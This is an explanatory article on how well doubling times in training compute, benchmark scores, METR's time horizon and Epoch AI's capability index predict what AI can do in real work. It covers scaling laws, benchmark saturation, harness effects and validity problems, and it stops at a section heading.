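# How well benchmark and compute doubling times predict what AI can do in real work

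## What do these trends measure, and what would it mean for them to predict real performance?

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often plot a quantity against time on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The points fall near a straight line, which the forecasters extend into the future. The quantity is most often the amount of computation used to train an AI model, an index that summarizes a model's test results, or the length of task that a model can complete.

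People often extend the trend line to make a claim about work, for instance that by 2030 AI will finish software projects that take a person a month. That claim depends on at least two predictions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the past trend will continue to a given future test score, and the second is that this score will indicate how useful the model is outside the test.

### What goes on the chart

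Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute measures an input to training, so what the model can do has to be measured separately.

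A measure of AI capability usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The score is always a stand-in, because nobody can measure reasoning directly the way one measures a person's height (a comparison from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

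Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves a better model two percentage points to gain.

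When models saturate a benchmark, researchers move to a harder one, and scores on the two can't be compared directly. A model that scores 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one has not got worse. The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that changing benchmarks every year or two makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. One remedy is to estimate a single score per model from many benchmarks, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another is to convert scores into time, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

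Every score also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model in a test (its tools, memory, prompts and budget). ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same setting (and 99.9% at a lower one) in the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize also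 found a large effect in its own runs.

### The arithmetic of doubling times

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. To turn it into yearly growth, raise 2 to the number of doublings in a year:

growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months.

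| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10× | 100× | 100,000× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× | 33,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 25× | 3,000× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× | 380× |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 2.3× | 8× |

Small differences between the doubling times in the first column quickly produce large differences in forecasts. For METR's time horizon, the choice between seven months and four is unsettled, because Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and signs of faster growth from 2024. If a model can complete one-hour tasks half the time, two years of seven-month doublings would bring its successors to tasks of about 11 hours, a bit more than one working day, at the same success rate. Four-month doublings would bring them to 64 hours, or eight working days. A forecast that uses the wrong one of these doubling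 times would be off by a factor of about six after two years and about 86 after five.

Some quantities have no doubling time. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year (14 since September 2024, on Epoch AI's dashboard), so its growth is linear. Where a doubling time does exist, it applies only to the quantity being measured, so a doubling in FLOP does not mean a doubling in usefulness.

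### From compute to output

Suppose the manager of a software team wants to use a compute trend to predict how much more her team will ship in 2028. She needs three links between the trend and her team's output.

- **Compute to benchmark score.** A model with so much training compute will reach such a score.
- **Score to usable work.** A model with that score will complete such a share of her team's tasks well enough for her to accept the result.
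- **Usable work to output.** Once AI does that share, the team will ship so much more.

Many forecasters plot benchmark scores against release dates and leave out compute. They assume that whatever has raised scores so far will keep raising them.

Each link can hold while another fails. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 36 points although the training compute was identical, which is a small failure of the link from compute to score.

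One reason a benchmark score may not predict usable work is that the benchmark lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture the ability people take it to capture. A spelling test is a poor measure of how well a child writes, however carefully the teacher marks it. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score is a poor guide to how well the model handles awkward ones. In their review of conference papers up to 2024, only about half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

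External validity is whether a test result also holds in the setting one cares about. A laboratory can measure a car's fuel consumption accurately on rollers, but a driver who commutes over hills in winter will still burn more. For AI, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions under which a benchmark score indicates wider ability: the model has not trained on the benchmark's data, and it has learned the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. Outsiders can rarely check the first condition. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes another problem, which more careful secrecy would not solve. Anyone who can specify a task precisely enough to score it can also optimise a model for similar tasks, and much real work is hard to specify that precisely.

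The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automated laboratory tests often overestimate how useful systems are in practice. They can also underestimate it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept improving as the model used more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), up to 50 million. An evaluator who stops the model much earlier will underestimate what it can do for a user who allows more tokens.

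How much usable work adds to output depends less on the model. If a team is held up by review, or by waiting for customers to decide, faster coding may do little to raise its output. In a note on the limits of its time horizon, METR (2026) adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

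Sarma and colleagues cite an extreme case of delay from research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They warn against assuming the same lag for software, which spreads far faster, and point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That warning is fair for adoption, but user counts don't measure output. Sarma and colleagues also note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are forecasting different things.

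### Rate and level

A trend can show the correct rate of improvement (the slope of the line) even if the level (the line's height on a given date) is wrong. For example, if a laboratory's fuel figures are always 20% too low, the yearly percentage improvement they show is still correct.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in their slope than in any particular model's horizon, because if they had picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor and the slope would stay the same. Similarly, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time, but the two doubling times were nearly the same, at 204 and 207 days.

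If the measured level is too high by some factor, the forecast date slips by a fixed amount, equal to the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. With a seven-month doubling time, a level five times too high delays the date by about 16 months, and one ten times too high delays it by about 23. This is why Kwa and colleagues could allow that their measurements might be off by a factor of 10 and still predict AI that handles days or weeks of software work in under a decade.

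METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. They were growing at similar rates, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, with a doubling time of around 20 months. If a forecast assumes the wrong growth rate, its error grows over time. Something that doubles every 20 months falls behind something that doubles every seven by a further factor of nearly five every two years.

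Much therefore depends on which kind of gap separates benchmarks from real work, and METR wrote in that comparison that it did not know. Some evidence points to a gap in level only. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast. However, Second Thoughts points out that none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 features, while the paper estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore does not cover work that messy.

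### What a fair test needs

The quickest way to check a forecasting method is a backtest, which means fitting the method to data up to a past date and scoring its predictions on what came later. For example, a café owner who predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature could fit the rule to summers up to 2024 and test it on 2025. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar check in reverse and found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019. This agreement is some evidence for the method, but weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because they already had the older results.

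A prediction needs a date and a threshold, whether it is tested against past or future results. "AI will soon do a month's work" can never turn out false, because "soon" sets no date. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when a model will be able to complete software tasks of 167 working hours, assuming the trend continues and carries over to real tasks (their introduction extends the interval to mid-2031). But a result on METR's own tasks would show only whether the trend predicted the score. Testing usefulness requires a separate dated prediction about use, such as the share of AI-written changes that a project's maintainers will accept by a given month.

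The measure also has to stay the same between the prediction and the outcome, but it rarely does. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it did not rerun its pre-2023 models, so it could not directly compare growth rates over the whole period. It joined its old estimates for those models to the new estimates and got the same doubling time as before, about seven months. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two trends share their earliest data. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also records a March 2026 correction to a fitting mistake and a May notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A forecaster who predicted a horizon for 2026 therefore needed to specify which version of the measure would count.

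The harness should also be chosen in advance, but the right choice is less clear. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a minimal shared harness and companies' own harnesses, because the first allows like-for-like comparison between companies and the second gives a better idea of what a model can do with the features built for it.

Finally, a prediction needs a stated margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Over two years, that range implies growth of between 8 and 21 times. The interval covers only noise in the data they had, and they wrote that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied outside the test.

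A forecaster can widen the margin to account for all of that, but a wider margin makes the forecast less informative. A predicted increase of 8 to 64 times over two years reflects the uncertainty fairly, but it leaves open whether the doubling time is seven months or four.

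## How is the growth of training compute measured, and how well does it predict benchmark scores?

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their largest models, so most points on a compute chart are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders base these estimates on either the model or the hardware, depending on which they know more about.

### Estimating the compute of one model

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict the next token in a vast amount of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustment costs about four more operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

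training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this formula for Pythia, a family of open research models. The largest has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. For newer models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

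The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and an average utilisation of 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true utilisation was 30%, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

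Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used both methods in OpenAI's influential 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Where they lacked better information, they assumed graphics chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and a direct count of operations gave 4.7 × 10^17. They aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three.

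An error of that size matters a lot when comparing two rival models but much less when estimating a long trend, because errors in both directions partly cancel across dozens of models.

The hardware formula also shows where the growth comes from. Epoch AI attributes roughly 40% of it to using more chips, and about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Faster chips account for most of the rest.

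### Why the published growth rates differ

Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than tenfold a year. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems, compared with 15 in the earlier analysis, and found much slower growth. Epoch AI tripled the number of estimates in 2024.

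| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models, June 2017–May 2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
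| Epoch AI | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Much of the disagreement is about which models to count. In late 2015, companies began to train a few models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest of the field. A single trend line from ordinary models in 2012 to one of these larger models in 2017 includes the jump between the two groups, so it is steeper than the growth within either. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the groups separately, but they sorted the models by intuition at first and said they were not confident in the distinction.

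AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, has a disproportionate effect on estimates of compute growth. Its developers spent most of its compute on simulating games. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest models at any time grew 4.2 times a year after 2018 if it excluded AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 times a year if it included them. Training compute for language models grew fast because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5 times a year once they had caught up around 2020.

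The 3.4-month doubling time soon failed as a forecast. It implied that training compute would grow about 550-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) and GPT-3 (May 2020). Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov which found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Amodei and Hernandez had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

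The slower rate has predicted compute more accurately. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and applied growth of 4 to 5 times a year, which put the largest model of December 2023 at 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This test was easier to pass because Gemini Ultra was in the data used to estimate the growth rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, the rate could have been between 3 and 7 times a year, and the prediction for Gemini Ultra between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

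Grok 4 is a fairer test because xAI released it in July 2025, after Epoch AI had recommended the 4-to-5 range as a baseline for the future. Extending that range from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26, falls within the forecast, though one model is a small sample.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

A correct forecast of compute is useful only if compute helps predict ability. Compute's best-established relationship is with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

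A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error or score to its compute, size or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls with compute along a power law. With a floor added, as is now usual, the formula is:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain even for the best possible model, because some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers fit E, A and α to small models and then calculate the loss of a larger one. If α were 0.15, every tenfold increase in compute would remove 29% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. Because the gap keeps shrinking, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the last.

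Loss behaves this regularly partly because it averages over an enormous number of small predictions. A benchmark score depends on far fewer, and an answer usually earns credit only if all of it is right. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves it 12% of the time. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. So as accuracy per step improves steadily, the score rises very little at first and then rapidly.

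A multiple-choice score is also harder to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and both can rise as the model gets better at predicting text. A model's average loss covers every kind of text, so it can fall a long way while the loss on the few kinds that matter for a given test changes little.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, staying near zero at first, then rising steeply, then leveling off near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part. When all the models so far score close to zero, many different curves fit the scores equally well.

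### How large the errors are

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen measured the errors in predicting benchmark scores for an earlier generation of models, extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

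Lourie, Hu and Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls, and found a close fit to a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. On the other tasks, scores jumped, fluctuated, or even got worse as loss fell. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment, such as the text used to measure loss, could also change the trend. A smooth curve on one task is therefore weak evidence that another task will have one.

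Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead a good fit can predict, a question both papers leave open. They used 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, all of which require the model to write out a solution. Without using loss, they fitted the same kind of power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For each compute limit, they fitted the law to all the Pythia models below it, including copies saved partway through training, and predicted the largest model's result.

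On GSM8K, predictions were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error in the logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at about 10%. An error of that size puts the prediction between 47% and 54% when the true pass rate is 50%, and between 8% and 13% when it is 10%. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

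A hundredfold is a decent range, since frontier compute takes almost three years to grow that much at five times a year. But the Pythia models share their training data and general design, and no leading company keeps its methods fixed for three years. In the fit by Schaeffer and colleagues, the floor for a single attempt at each GSM8K problem was about 2. If the logarithms are natural, extra compute alone would never raise the pass rate above roughly 14%, but later models with other data and methods have scored above 90%.

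They also tried a formula that treats parameters and training tokens separately. It fit the existing results more closely than the compute formula did, but it was not significantly better at predicting the largest model. A third formula used the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the models in the fit had about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were about as accurate as the other formulas' predictions. It is also less useful for long-range forecasts, because a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for a model that does not exist yet.

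### Why compute has become a weaker guide

In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and estimated that larger scale explained about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. GPT-5 did not fit that view well. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

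One reason is reinforcement learning. After the initial training on text (pretraining), developers have the model attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful answers more likely. The formula with the factor of six covers only pretraining. To estimate the rest, you need to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, and companies rarely publish either. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year at the frontier began with the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on this kind of training. Among other models, Epoch AI reports a rise of only 6 points a year.

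Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, because they write long chains of intermediate steps. More steps can improve the result from the same trained model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the simplest version of this by counting how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the floor in the fitted formula disappeared. Extra attempts only help in practice if someone can tell which one is correct, as with a verifiable task, where success can be checked quickly and automatically.

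Improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of this reduction range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024, matching it in 2026 would take about 10^24 FLOP at the low rate and 3 × 10^21 at the high one. The range is wide largely because the estimates measure different things.

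The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Using benchmark scores instead, Ho and colleagues got higher estimates, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier work. Higher estimates are to be expected because scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, which loss on ordinary text mostly does not reflect.

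The figures near 60 track the least compute anyone has used to match an older model. Developers of small models can often train them on text generated by a much stronger model, and the total leaves out the compute that went into that stronger model. Such estimates also depend on a few unusually efficient models at each level of ability. They are useful for predicting how soon a capability will require little compute, but multiplying them by the growth of frontier compute would greatly overstate progress at the frontier.

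The low estimate makes more sense for that purpose. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, together they grow 15-fold, and compute contributes about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, close to Epoch AI's two-thirds. A forecaster who tracks only compute therefore misses a large and uncertain part of what drives the scores, even before counting reinforcement learning.

Public information about training compute is also becoming scarcer. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If the fivefold trend has continued, someone should have trained a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These totals set limits on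 what a company could have done, but they are a poor substitute for figures on particular models.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

One response is to measure loss directly instead of inferring it from compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and Pachocki wants companies to publish the perplexity of their base models (the models as they stand after pretraining). He also wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

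A small change in a model's loss can accompany a large change in what it can do. OpenAI measured its models' loss, as log-perplexity, on internal code that it kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki describes as groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

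Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of progress because it captures improvements in pretraining efficiency, which a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, described as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. It also does not saturate the way an exam does, although Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the lowest possible perplexity, and nobody knows what that is.

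Perplexity's record as a predictor of ability is much weaker. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone, the scale of Ho and colleagues shows a gain worth about two years of frontier progress. The reason, as Pachocki acknowledges, is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

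Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may now be more informative than it was in those years. Some of the pattern could still come from how it was measured. thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

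Tokenizers also make it hard to compare companies' models. If a tokenizer cuts a passage into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so a model's perplexity per token is higher even if it predicts the passage equally well. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing a model's total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of tokens, which removes most of the dependence on tokenizers. The companies would also need a shared set of test data that none of them had trained on.

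Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. A scaling law might predict when a company will reach 0.70, but the company would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

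## How are scores from many benchmarks joined into one trend?

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. That took fourteen months, which is fairly ordinary, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

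Treating that rise as exponential gives a doubling time of a little over three months and a predicted score of 195% for the end of 2026. The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The 5% was on the original 50, and the 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI issued in June 2026. The title of Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* indicates that the correction was large, but it accounts for little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model would have solved only about 9% of the others.

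So a long trend needs a scale that has no upper limit and can include new or repaired benchmarks alongside the old ones.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues built the scale behind the ECI by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both in the same units. Each benchmark also has a slope. The formula for a model's score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

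C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units below it scores 12%. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

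With the formula, we can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. Suppose model A took only an easy test and model B took only a hard one, but model M took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Capability |
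|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested (formula gives 2%) | 0 |
| M | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| B | Not tested (formula gives 98%) | 50% | 4 |

M scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scored 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is two units above M's capability, at 4. B scored 50% on the hard test, so B's capability is also 4, four units above A's.

The comparison between A and B depends heavily on M's scores. If M had scored 5% on the hard test instead of 12%, the estimates of the test's difficulty and B's capability would both be 4.9, and the gap between A and B would be almost a quarter wider. One linking model also isn't enough to estimate a benchmark's slope, so a real fit needs many overlapping results.

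Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They used a standard least-squares program to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the formula's scores, they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0.

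The program used no release dates or compute figures, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. The line is therefore a finding about the scores rather than a built-in assumption. It does depend on the choice of S-curve, because another curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

The scale is least reliable at the top. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these are probably too high.

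### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model. This works fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

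In a more recent case, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra's ECI as 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A software manager who chose by the overall index would pick the model with the weaker coding scores.

The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a competing index and revised it twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second, which dropped a saturated science test. Neither model changed between versions, but they tied at 53 in the third, which added tests of command-line work and office automation. Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI, and Todd guesses in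 *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's.

Adding a hard benchmark lowers every model's simple average but leaves the models' ECI scores roughly the same, because the ECI assigns that benchmark a high difficulty. The skills that count most still depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

### How fast the index has risen

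Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has an ECI of 150. On this scale, the frontier has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the analysis.

The evidence that this is faster than before comes mainly from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers the best models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the models' scores, then two straight lines joined at a break. The break fit best at April 2024, with scores growing 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

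Two lines always fit at least as closely as one, so the analysis used two measures that penalise the extra parameters. The trend with a break was 13.5 times better supported on one measure and 5.7 times on the other. It also scored better in 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the data on the first measure and about 80% on the second. But the fit used only 17 frontier models, and the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.1. The break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis is decent evidence that progress sped up, but only weak evidence that the rate doubled.

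Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. It did not compare a sudden break in the trend with a smooth, gradual acceleration.

April 2024 is an odd date for that explanation, since OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until September. A later Epoch AI analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and the two lines do not meet. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at about 137 and the other is at about 133. Reasoning models seem to have brought a one-off jump of nearly five points as well as steeper growth. Two lines that must join cannot show a jump, so the best fit with joined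 lines probably starts the steeper climb too early. The later analysis's figure of 14 points a year is safer for forecasting because it excludes the jump.

The later line was accurate in one small test. Its last data point is from June 2026, and it gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. Astra came out that day and scored 166.

METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but this is only partly independent confirmation. Both measures rely heavily on verifiable tasks, the kind developers can most easily use for reinforcement learning. If such training raised scores on these tasks more than it raised general ability, both measures would have sped up anyway.

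### What a point means

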